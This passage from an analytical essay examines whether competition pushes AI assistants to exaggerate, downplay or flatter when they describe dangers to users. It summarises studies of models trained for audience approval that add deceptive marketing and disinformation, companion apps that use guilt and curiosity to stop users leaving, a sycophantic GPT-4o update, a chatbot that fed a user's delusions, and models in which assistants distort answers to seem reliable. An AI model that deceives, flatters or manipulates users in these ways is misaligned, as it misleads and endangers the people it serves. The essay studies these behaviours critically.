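| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
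| | | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Encouraging harm | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Rejection fine-tuning had broadly similar effects. Under both methods, every problem became more common even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The one exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common.

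Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. With text feedback alone, Llama gained 5.9 points, and about three more of its pitches in every thousand were misleading. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled.

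Some of the new falsehoods were alarming. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported 80 deaths, while the source article reported at least 78. A candidate previously described as a "defender of our Constitution" was now described as fighting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. The sales pitches, however, made products sound better than they were, and one invented a silicone case for a watch. So the experiment supports the broader claim that models trained to win an audience exaggerate in whichever direction wins, not only toward alarm.

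El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They didn't do this for elections or social media. The models all wrote for sellers, candidates and people posting news, rather than answering users' questions, and the simulated audience couldn't discover later that a claim was false.

### Keeping users from leaving

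Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, are closer to assistants because they hold conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when users say goodbye. In 200 trials per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, fear of missing out or another emotional tactic to delay the user, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics, so commercial pressure evidently leaves companies some choice.

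To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and could stay or leave. The table shows three of the farewells:

| Farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
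| Missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed longer out of curiosity or anger rather than guilt or enjoyment, even when the message seemed designed to make them feel guilty. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, people imagined receiving these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 for the neutral message, 70 for the guilt message and 43 for the missing-out message, which did not differ significantly from the neutral one. Clumsy manipulation may therefore drive customers away, while arousing their curiosity seems to carry little risk of losing them. However, these were stated intentions about a fictional app, and people don't always do what they intend.

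None of these farewells exaggerated a danger, but one that hinted at danger would be easy to write: "Before you go, there's one thing about that swelling you should know." It withholds something the user wants to hear, as the most effective farewell did, and gives them a better reason to stay. De Freitas and colleagues chose to study companions instead of general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may be different for someone who came for medical information.

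### When the user has already asked

The Upworthy result is about clicks on headlines, which compete for attention with everything else on the page. It has no direct counterpart here, because an assistant already has the attention of the person who typed the question about the calf and doesn't need to frighten them into reading the answer.

An alarming answer could affect whether the user asks another question or comes back the next day, depending on the kind of alarm. A user who is told "Call an ambulance now" leaves the conversation, while one who is told "This could be several things, and some of them are serious" keeps typing. A company that rewarded long conversations would therefore favor vague worry over urgent instructions. This would harm a user with a blood clot, who would be frightened but still at home instead of getting emergency care.

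Alarm also harms an assistant's user more than it harms a reader. A reader who clicks on a scary headline loses a minute, while a user who goes to an emergency department for a strain may lose a night and a good deal of money. Research on avoidance suggests that people avoid information when they expect it to be bad. If so, an assistant with a reputation for frightening people may get fewer questions about health.

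Suggested follow-up questions bring back some of the headline's incentives, because each is a single line competing for a tap. After a calibrated answer about the calf, the assistant might offer "How to stretch a strained calf" or "Signs that a clot has reached your lungs". The second is useful to someone with a 10 in 100 chance of a clot. But if a company chose its suggestions by how many people tapped them, and frightening ones got more taps, users could go from a balanced answer to increasingly frightening ones. The companion-app results make this plausible, because curiosity held people longest.

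### Messages nobody asked for

The comparison with headlines is closest when an assistant sends a message before the user has asked anything. On a phone's lock screen, that message has to compete with notifications from other apps to get opened. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse, which Chiang Rai Times' *OpenAI's Introduces ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) called "The AI That Wakes Up Before You Do" in a headline. By June 2026 the company was promoting scheduled tasks, which Begeek's *ChatGPT lance un hub dédié pour gérer les tâches programmées* (2026) expected to replace Pulse before long. Schwartz's *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning* (2026) said ChatGPT could now "nag you, brief you, and monitor things".

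A user can ask ChatGPT for a news briefing at 7:30 every weekday, or have it watch an air fare or a share price. *9亿人免费用，GPT私人秘书来了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that these monitoring tasks stay silent until there is something worth reporting. In late August 2026 OpenAI opened scheduled tasks to free users, who can have up to three active tasks, running at most once a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Plus and Pro subscribers can also have a new email or workplace message trigger a task.

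With scheduled tasks, the user picks the subject and usually the time, which limits the assistant's opportunities to raise alarm. OpenAI's newer "dots" have more discretion. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from 2 December 2026, describes them as assistants that learn what matters to a user and "find ways to help before you ask". They are now available worldwide on the Plus plan. The company's examples are mild, such as an unexpected rise in an internet bill, a price cut on a television the user has just bought, or a clash in a volunteer schedule. But a dot has to judge which of these to mention, much as a news editor does, and the same judgment would apply to a product recall, a falling investment or a disease outbreak near the user's home.

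Any such system needs a threshold for what is worth a message. If the threshold is too high, users miss real dangers. If it is too low, they get false alarms and eventually switch the messages off. Suppose that each false alarm makes 5% of the people who receive it turn off alerts for good. Compare a cautious version of the product, which sends one false alarm a month, with a jumpy version that sends four:

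| | Cautious version | Jumpy version |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms received per original user, month 1 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Month 6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Month 12 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Users with alerts still on after a year | 54% | 9% |

If people open both versions' alerts equally often, the jumpy version brings more visits in each of the first nine months, and the cautious version moves ahead in the tenth. The 5% is invented, and with a higher figure the cautious version would move ahead sooner. But with these numbers, a company that ran a two-week A/B test and counted visits would choose the jumpy version and lose most of its audience for alerts within the year.

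## The case that competition rewards agreement with whatever the user already believes

The cases for reassurance and for alarm predict opposite mistakes. An assistant that agreed with its users would make both, falsely reassuring people who already felt safe and exaggerating the danger to people who were already worried. If people dislike answers that contradict them, competition will reward assistants for agreeing.

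This idea comes from the economics of news. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories without printing anything false. In its example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate and leaves out the old one. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of just 0.2 points and never gives the level. Each quotes a respectable expert who agrees with its headline.

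### One rule, two errors

Let d be what the evidence shows, b what the reader believes and s the slant, so that the paper reports d + s. The reader's loss from reading it is:

loss = c × s² + f × (d + s − b)²

The first term represents the time and effort readers need to work out what really happened from a slanted report. The second represents their discomfort at reading a report that clashes with their beliefs. The weights c and f set how much each term matters. Because both terms are squared, readers barely notice small gaps but strongly dislike large ones.

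A publisher that wants this reader's business chooses the slant with the smallest loss. At that point, a little more slant would add as much to the first term as it takes off the second:

2c × s + 2f × (d + s − b) = 0

s = f/(c + f) × (b − d)

The report is therefore a weighted average of the evidence and the reader's belief. When c = f, it lands halfway between them.

Now suppose an assistant follows the same rule for the sore calf, where the evidence supports a 10 in 100 chance of a clot. The table shows the chance (out of 100) that two users would hear:

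| User | Belief | No taste for agreement (f = 0) | Equal weights (f = c) | Strong taste for agreement (f = 3c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened | 40 | 10 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Calm | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

With equal weights, the frightened user hears a number 15 points too high and the calm user a number 4 points too low. The errors are lopsided because the true risk is low and nobody can expect a risk below zero. The answer therefore never falls below half the true risk, but it can rise to many times the true risk. If the real danger is 1 in 1,000, a user who fears 40 in 100 hears about 20 in 100, which is about 200 times the true risk. A user who is sure that nothing is wrong hears 1 in 2,000. For rare dangers, agreement distorts the number much more for a frightened user than for a calm one, although calm users may be far more common.

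An assistant that shades its answers toward users' beliefs can mislead even users whose beliefs are sensible. Suppose a user correctly believes that calf symptoms like theirs are caused by a clot 10% of the time, then mentions recent surgery and other details that raise the risk to 40%. An assistant that gives equal weight to the user's belief and the actual risk says 25%. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that slant occurs even when readers are right on average, because readers still don't like changing their minds. In medicine, this would give false reassurance to well-informed people whose cases are unusually serious.

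### What rivals do to the slant

If readers care only about accuracy, newspapers in this model don't slant the news, with or without a competitor, and competition only lowers the price.

When all readers share a mistaken belief, competition also drives the price to zero (the model ignores printing costs), but the news stays just as slanted. Two newspapers slant exactly as much as a monopolist would, and so would any larger number, because a newspaper that reported more accurately would please its readers less. By the same reasoning, if nearly everyone overestimates some danger, ten competing assistants would all overestimate it too.

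When readers disagree, competition makes the slant worse. A monopolist newspaper aims at the average belief, as long as beliefs aren't too far apart. Two rival newspapers move away from each other, because being different reduces price competition and lets each charge more. If beliefs are spread evenly, each newspaper aims at a point one and a half times as far from the middle as its most extreme readers are.

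Take a different symptom, for which users' estimates run evenly from 10 to 50 in 100 and average out to the right figure, 30. One mild case has a risk of only 10. With equal weights, users would hear these numbers about it:

| Source | User who expects 10 | User who expects 30 | User who expects 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source for everyone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two rival sources | 5 | 5 or 35 | 35 |
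| A source that tailors each answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The two rivals give more extreme answers than any of these users would choose, since the most frightened user would be happiest with 30.

This result depends on price competition, but most users of AI assistants pay nothing. If the price is fixed at zero, a source can't charge more for being different, and it gains users by moving toward the middle. The model's prediction of polarization therefore applies better to competing subscriptions than to free assistants.

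Slanted newspapers can still leave a diligent reader well informed. In the model, papers slant by leaving facts out. An alarmist paper omits good news and a reassuring one omits bad news, so someone who reads both gets all the facts. But if both papers slant the same way, the less slanted one contains everything in the other, so reading the more slanted one as well adds nothing.

### When every user gets a separate answer

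Unlike a newspaper, which prints one edition for all its readers, an assistant writes a new answer for each user. If it has information about what a user believes, it can tailor the answer to that person alone. Companies competing for that user are then in the same position as newspapers whose readers all think alike, so competition makes the service cheaper or better in other ways but does not change the slant.

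Tailoring removes the incentive to give the most extreme answers. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that a monopolist with two newspapers would make them different to suit readers' tastes, but wouldn't go beyond the most extreme readers. An assistant can likewise tailor its answers to every user without going beyond the most extreme users. In the table, its answers miss the true figure of 10 by an average of 10 points, the same as a single source aimed at the middle. Two rival sources miss by an average of 15.

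But tailoring also makes it less useful to check a second source. A frightened user who asks ChatGPT about the calf and then checks with Gemini could get two answers that both lean toward a clot and omit the same comforting facts. The second answer would look like independent confirmation. Disagreement among newspaper readers helps by keeping both sides of the story in print, but it helps much less if each reader sees only the edition written for them.

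### How far newspapers follow their readers

There is good evidence that publishers cater to readers' beliefs. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the political slant of 429 American daily newspapers by comparing their news stories with speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans used the phrase "death tax" 365 times and Democrats used it 35 times. Republicans used "estate tax", another name for the same tax, 46 times and Democrats used it 195 times. A newspaper whose language resembled the Republicans' counted as leaning right.

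Readers' politics explained about 22% of the differences in slant among newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Right-leaning papers also sold better in the more Republican zip codes of their market. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a typical newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, though the margin of error is wide.

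The link could also exist because newspapers shape their readers' politics. To check, the researchers used church attendance to predict how conservative each area was, since a local paper is unlikely to affect how often people go to church. The link remained when they used these predictions.

Most of these newspapers had no local competitor, so the study shows that publishers follow their readers, but not that competition makes them do so. This fits the model, in which monopolists also cater to beliefs. Readers and owners together explain only about a quarter of the variation. The index also compares newspapers with each other instead of with the truth, and it covers political subjects, where a mistaken reader seldom suffers personally for the error.

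Owners may influence coverage more when their own money is involved. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite research showing that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favorably if their parent companies stood to gain from it.

### Agreement in long conversations

Assistants can reinforce dark moods as readily as cheerful ones. OpenAI said its withdrawn GPT-4o update fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions, as described earlier. These behaviors go well beyond flattery, though the company gave no figures for how often they occurred. An assistant that validates doubts could easily tell a worried user that the doctor who dismissed their swelling was probably careless.

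Agreement may do more damage over weeks of conversation than in a single answer. In early 2025 an accountant named Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and mentions almost 300 others that the Human Line Project has collected. It then uses a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone could lead a perfectly rational person into delusion.

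In their example, a user isn't sure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. When it is impartial, it picks one at random and reports it accurately. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
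4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that is never sycophantic to one that always is. The user starts each 100-round conversation undecided, at 50-50. A spiral is "catastrophic" if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood at some point.

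Each piece of evidence for the falsehood multiplies the user's odds on it by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), so she reaches 99% confidence in it once she has heard 12 more pieces for the falsehood than for the truth. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens to half the users of a chatbot that is always sycophantic, because whichever opinion they voice first gets support, which makes them more likely to voice it again. Even when only a tenth of the responses were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. The paper cites a 2025 estimate that leading models were sycophantic in 50 to 70% of responses.

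A chatbot that made up random claims, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic one. So in this model, agreeing with the user causes harm beyond that caused by false claims alone.

The researchers tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that states only true facts but chooses which ones to state. Each of the two pieces of evidence it can choose from has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so at least one does 64% of the time. A user who says that vaccines are dangerous therefore hears a true fact in support 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. Spirals were less common with this chatbot but still occurred.

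The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along and discounted what it said. This worked well against a very sycophantic chatbot, because users soon noticed the sycophancy. But when 10 to 50% of responses were sycophantic, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot.

Some excess risk remained even with the remedies combined, once a fifth or more of the responses were sycophantic. Warned users were more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that made things up, probably because a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect. A company that stops its assistant from inventing facts but still trains it to please users would be building something close to that truthful chatbot.

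Because the chatbot only supports the user's latest opinion, it can cause either alarm or false reassurance. The simulated user comes to fear a safe vaccine, but if the vaccine were dangerous, a user who first said it was safe could be persuaded to take it.

The simulated user has no other source of information, though, and nothing that happens to her can prove the chatbot wrong. The model therefore fits long conversations about things users can't easily check, such as a conspiracy, a distant threat or a supposed discovery, better than it fits a few questions about a sore calf that will soon get better or worse. In the real conversations studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas were of grand significance, and chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against what users believed. These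 conversations came from people whose beliefs had already spiraled, so they can't show how often agreement leads to delusion. They also mostly illustrate inflated hopes rather than inflated dangers.

### Anxious users who keep asking

In the newspaper model, people want to hear what they believe. Anxious people often want to hear the opposite, so they are a good test of whether assistants agree with what users believe or tell them what they want to hear.

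The conflict is clearest in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing, repetitive thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress, such as asking for reassurance. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) imagine a patient who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. They expect that a chatbot might accept the premise that there is something to fear, list unlikely ways he could have been infected, and offer soothing words. Such an answer would go along with both his belief that he may be in danger and his wish to be reassured. He would feel better for a while but come away with new things to worry about.

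Even accurate reassurance can harm people with OCD. In the standard treatment, patients face what they fear without asking for reassurance or performing other rituals, so that they learn that the expected disaster doesn't happen. An instant answer removes the uncertainty before they can learn this. Relatives get tired of answering and may agree with a therapist to stop, but a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour, and patients can regenerate the reply until it addresses their exact doubt. The answer "You can't catch HIV from a door handle" is as well calibrated the fortieth time as the first, but by then it has become part of the illness.

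Some people do turn to AI assistants for reassurance. Participants in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* asked ChatGPT for help with worry, panic attacks and OCD, among other problems. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) analyzed 100 Reddit posts about AI from a forum for people with OCD and concluded that current chatbots harm people with the disorder by providing endless reassurance. People who post about AI on such a forum are likely to be having trouble with it, so the posts don't show how common the problem is.

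Interviews give a more mixed picture. *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* (Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual et al., 2026) reports on interviews with 24 people with OCD in 2024. Many used online information to check their fears, although most of their examples involved search engines and social media rather than chatbots. One said of looking up symptoms, "As soon as I see it, I kind of feel better", but then felt the need to keep looking until there were more possible illnesses to worry about. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang et al., 2026), an analysis of what the same 24 people said about AI, reports widespread doubts about its accuracy and a preference for reassurance from human experts. Assistants have improved a great deal since 2024, so that distrust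 may have faded.

Reassurance doesn't reliably calm the people who want it most. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. Whether chatbots have the same effect is unknown. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* finds no direct evidence so far that chatbots cause cyberchondria, a spiral of online searching and growing worry about health. Zaboski and colleagues say nobody has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with treatment for OCD.

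If the pattern carries over to assistants, it would give companies a bad incentive, because a person who feels better for ten minutes and then asks again looks like a loyal customer in the usage figures. An answer that mixes comfort and alarm, like the imagined reply about the door handle, might do more to keep this person typing than a purely comforting or purely frightening one.

### When the assistant can't tell what the user believes

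An assistant can't agree with a belief it doesn't know about. In the question about the calf, the user writes only that it has been sore and swollen since a flight and asks whether to worry, so either the calm or the frightened user could have written it.

In that situation, the assistant can only guess what the user believes. Mullainathan and Shleifer prove that the best report for a mixed audience slants toward the audience's average belief. Suppose that four in five people who send the question expect a 2 in 100 chance of a clot and the fifth fears 40 in 100. Their average belief is 9.6 in 100. If the assistant gave equal weight to that average and the true figure of 10, it would tell everyone 9.8. If it could distinguish the two groups, it would tell the first 6 and the second 25. An assistant that knows less about its users can therefore be more accurate, if the users' mistakes roughly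 cancel out.

They may not cancel out. If half the people asking were frightened, the average belief would be 21, and everyone would hear 15.5. This could easily happen with health questions. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* cites a 2024 study in which over half the users of symptom-checking apps had clinically relevant levels of health anxiety. But the research on avoidance suggests that many frightened people never ask, which would pull the average down.

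Users often reveal what they think. They may write "it's probably nothing, but", or add that a husband thinks they are overreacting, or mention an uncle who died of a clot. They reveal more in a long conversation, and an assistant with memory can use what it has learned in later ones. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a general increase. If the agreement theory is right, answers to the same medical question should differ more between users as assistants learn more about them.

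Not every such difference is sycophancy. An uncle's clot explains the user's fear, but a family history of clots can also raise the user's own risk. A calibrated answer should account for the family history and ignore the fear. To detect sycophancy, a researcher would have to change what the user believes without changing the medical facts.

Many users have no firm belief to agree with. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that all readers hold their beliefs equally firmly, which is more plausible for politics than for questions about a swollen leg. Someone who has never heard of deep-vein clots won't feel contradicted by any number, so f is close to zero and there is no reason to slant toward a prior. The user's taste for comfort or drama could still affect the answer. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, agreement can turn an undecided user's passing remark into a firm belief, but this takes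 many rounds of conversation, and most conversations about a symptom are shorter than that.

The stakes also matter, because a user who is wrong about a clot may die, while a reader who is wrong about unemployment loses little. People who understand this should care more about accuracy when they ask about their health, which makes c larger relative to f. If c were nine times f, the frightened user would hear 13 and the calm user 9.2, both close to the true figure of 10. But users can only penalize slant they notice, and someone who can't tell a slanted medical answer from an unslanted one will act as if c were small, however much they care about the truth.

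## The case that competition rewards accuracy, and how users' checking bears on it

A doctor, a scan or a rival assistant may expose a slanted answer that a user didn't catch, and a user who learns that an assistant got a danger wrong can leave. If this happens often enough, calibrated answers are the most profitable. People have made this argument about the press for centuries, and economists have worked out some of the conditions under which it holds. But a company whose only aim is to look reliable may still do better by distorting its answers, in a direction that depends on how its users check them.

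### What rivals add

The simplest argument for competition is that a rational listener who hears enough independent, informative evidence will end up believing the truth. But Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, point out that the number of companies doesn't reliably indicate the amount of evidence. A single newspaper with good reporters can gather many pieces of evidence, while ten newspapers that reprint the same wire story add only one between them. Similarly, if several assistants learned about swollen legs from the same websites, their agreement about a user's swollen calf adds little evidence.

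A better argument is that competition can give a company reason to look for dangers it would otherwise miss. Suppose some companies spot every danger, weaker ones must spend money to do so, and users can't tell which are which. A weaker company with no rival saves the money, because users never see what it missed. If a rival spots every danger, the weaker company's missing warning stands out and damages its reputation. It then has reason to spend the money, provided the cost isn't too high.

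Competition also makes it harder to suppress news of a danger. In a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, a government bribes news companies not to report a story. Any company that reported it alone would collect all the revenue from the story, so each bribe has to be at least that large. If news of a product defect is worth $10 million to the only company that reports it (an invented figure), silencing two companies costs at least $20 million and silencing ten at least $100 million.

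Even a biased source may report the facts when its audience can learn them elsewhere. In the 1870s, a New York newspaper accused several congressmen, most of them Republicans, of taking bribes in the Crédit Mobilier affair. Republican papers at first called the story a lie, while Democratic and independent papers reported more of the facts. Eventually the Republican papers reported as many facts as the others. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest that their editors feared losing credibility with readers who would hear the facts anyway.

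Sources can pressure each other to be accurate without sharing customers. The *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times* hardly compete for readers, but each can expose the other's mistakes on national news. Similarly, a hospital website or a newspaper health column can pressure an assistant to be accurate even if the assistant loses no subscribers to them.

However, assistants are harder to police than newspapers in one respect. Anyone, including a rival, can read a newspaper's story, but the answer about the calf appears on only one person's screen. Rivals can ask the assistant the same question and would catch a mistake it makes with everyone. They are less likely to discover that it gives frightened users a different answer from the one it gives calm users.

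Gentzkow and Shapiro expect competition to work well against outright falsehoods and the omission of major facts, but less reliably against subtle spin. Two top editors of *The New York Times* resigned after a reporter's stories were exposed as fraudulent. GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that users protested. But three accurate paragraphs about harmless causes of leg swelling give a user much less to object to.

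Whether a source loses customers when a rival exposes its slant also depends on why people like sources that agree with them. It will lose customers if they take agreement as a sign of accuracy, but not if they enjoy agreement for its own sake, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assume.

### Agreeing in order to look competent

It can be rational to treat a source's agreement with one's own beliefs as a sign of accuracy. Someone who is sure that Elvis Presley is dead has good reason to distrust a tabloid that reports he is alive. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2005; journal version 2006) shows that this gives a source a reason to lean toward what its audience already believes, even if nobody enjoys being agreed with.

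Suppose that 30 in 100 people with certain symptoms have a clot and the rest have a strain, and that an assistant can answer only "clot" or "strain". An excellent assistant is always right, so it says "clot" 30 times in 100. A mediocre one is right 80% of the time, whichever condition the person has. If it is honest, it says "clot" 38 times in 100, for 24 of the 30 clots and 14 of the 70 strains. It names the less likely condition more often than it occurs, which reveals that it is mediocre.

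Suppose a user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre, and assumes it is honest either way. If she never learns which diagnosis was right, hearing "clot" lowers her estimate that the assistant is excellent to 44% (30 out of 68), and hearing "strain" raises it to 53% (70 out of 132). When a mediocre assistant's evidence points to a clot, that evidence is right 63% of the time, but the assistant still looks better if it says "strain".

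If a scan reveals the truth, a wrong answer proves that the assistant is mediocre, while a right one raises the user's estimate that it is better than mediocre to 56%. When the evidence points to a clot, an honest answer leaves that estimate at 35% on average, compared with 20% for "strain." With these numbers, honesty is the better policy if she has at least about a 38% chance of learning the truth.

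The general prediction is that bias shrinks when the audience gets independent evidence of what happened, and that competition between independently owned sources can reduce it. Gentzkow and Shapiro report a variety of evidence from news markets consistent with both predictions. The direction of the bias depends on what the audience expects. If most people with a certain symptom expect a blood clot, and they are usually right, a mediocre assistant will look better by saying "clot" too often.

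### When companies' biases cancel out

Companies may have aims besides looking competent, such as steering users toward a sponsor's product. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that competition can make such biases harmless if they offset one another. In their example, a doctor consults several AI models about treatment. Each model's maker wants patients to get well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. No single model is trustworthy, but each drug has only one manufacturer, so a prescription that benefits one company hurts the others. When the companies' aims are averaged, their drug preferences cancel out and only the aim of good treatment remains.

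The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs must match the user's payoff. For every action she might take and every way the world might be,

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c = u, to within an error of ε

Here U₁, U₂ and so on are the companies' payoffs, u is the user's, c is a constant, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

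Suppose she tries out all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best. Leaving the error aside, the proof goes like this:

1. Imagine that she ends up worse off than she would be with an ideal assistant, whose aims are exactly hers.
2. Any company could win her over by offering the ideal assistant instead.
3. If the market has settled down, no company wants to do this. Each must therefore like what she does now at least as much as what she would do with the ideal assistant.
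4. Her payoff is an average of theirs, so she must like it at least as much too. This contradicts step 1.

With the error included, she can lose at most 2ε compared with the ideal.

In the calf example, suppose one company earns a commission when users book a scan, while another belongs to an insurer that pays for scans. If the sums are equal and both companies otherwise want what is best for the user, their biases cancel. But if both earn the commission, no set of weights removes the bias. Adding companies helps only if their biases differ. If all of them gain from users coming back worried, or all gain from users coming back soothed, this theorem offers users little protection, however many companies compete.

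The companies in the model also care about what the user does, even if she does it on a rival's advice, rather than about winning customers for their own sake. Collina and colleagues also assume that she knows how each assistant behaves, uses it in the best possible way and draws correct conclusions from its answers. Real users would struggle to compare assistants this well. In a month's trial, they would learn very little about how an assistant handles a danger that strikes one person in 1,000.

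Some of their experiments test whether suitable weights exist. The researchers had an AI model rate films under 100 differently worded instructions and compared the results with human ratings. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best single version, but a plain average did worse than that version. In small simulated markets, going from one company to two usually made the user significantly better off. None of these experiments involved descriptions of danger. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to users with different aims, and to companies that care how many people take a particular action.

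### Looking as reliable as advertised

The company that Cheng and Reshidi study has no product to push and gains nothing from agreement. Its only worry is that users will leave if they conclude that its assistant is less reliable than advertised. The advertising may describe graduate-level mathematics, while the user wants to know about her leg, so she has to judge from the answers how good the assistant is in her field. In the model:

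1. The company decides during training how its assistant will turn its own estimate into an answer. The user knows this policy.
2. The assistant looks at the evidence, forms an estimate and answers according to the policy.
3. The user may check the answer. If she does, she learns the truth.
4. She updates her belief about whether the assistant is as reliable as advertised.

An honest estimate is a weighted average of what the user expected and what the evidence shows. A better assistant gives the evidence more weight, so its answers are more spread out around users' expectations and closer to the truth. A weaker assistant meant to pass for a better one gives answers that are less spread out and less accurate.

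This gives the company's loss three parts. Mismatch is the difference between the pattern of the assistant's answers and the pattern that an assistant as good as advertised would produce, and it does damage even if nobody checks. Exposure is the harm from checks on answers that are honest but less accurate than the advertising promised. Distortion is the extra harm from a check when the company has moved the answer away from the honest estimate. Written out:

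loss = mismatch + D × average of c + average of [c × (r − h)²] / (2v)

Here c is the chance that the user checks a particular answer, h is how far the honest estimate is from what she expected, and r is how far the assistant's answer is from what she expected. D is the average damage from checking an honest answer, and v is the uncertainty (variance) that would remain after an answer from the advertised assistant. The loss is the average fall in the natural logarithm of the user's odds that the assistant is as good as advertised.

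Suppose the prior precision is 1, so the truth varies around the user's expectation with a variance of 1. Cheng and Reshidi measure an assistant's precision by the weight its honest estimate gives to its evidence. Suppose the advertised precision is 0.9 and the true precision is 0.5. If the assistant were as precise as advertised, its honest answers would have a variance of 0.9 around the user's expectation, and the truth would have a variance of 0.1 around those answers. At the true precision, both variances are 0.5. So v is 0.1, and D is ½ × (0.5/0.1 − 1 − ln(0.5/0.1)), or about 1.20.

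In this model, honest answers are never the company's best choice. Even if users check every answer, the company gains by moving each one 1% farther from what the user expected. This lowers mismatch by about 0.0044 and raises distortion by only 0.00025, because distortion grows with the square of the change.

A better pattern of checking can't remove the incentive either. An answer 3 units from the user's expectation comes from the advertised assistant about 41 times as often as from the honest weaker one, and this ratio grows without limit as answers get more distant. At any distance, the average harm from checking an honest answer is 1.20, equivalent to dividing the user's odds by 3.3. Checks therefore can't offset the advantage of looking bold when answers are distant enough, and Cheng and Reshidi prove that an assistant always gains from some distortion.

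### Checking every answer equally often

Suppose users check a fixed share a of answers, regardless of their content. Cheng and Reshidi show that the best policy then multiplies every honest departure from the user's expectation by the same number, k, which follows directly from the loss.

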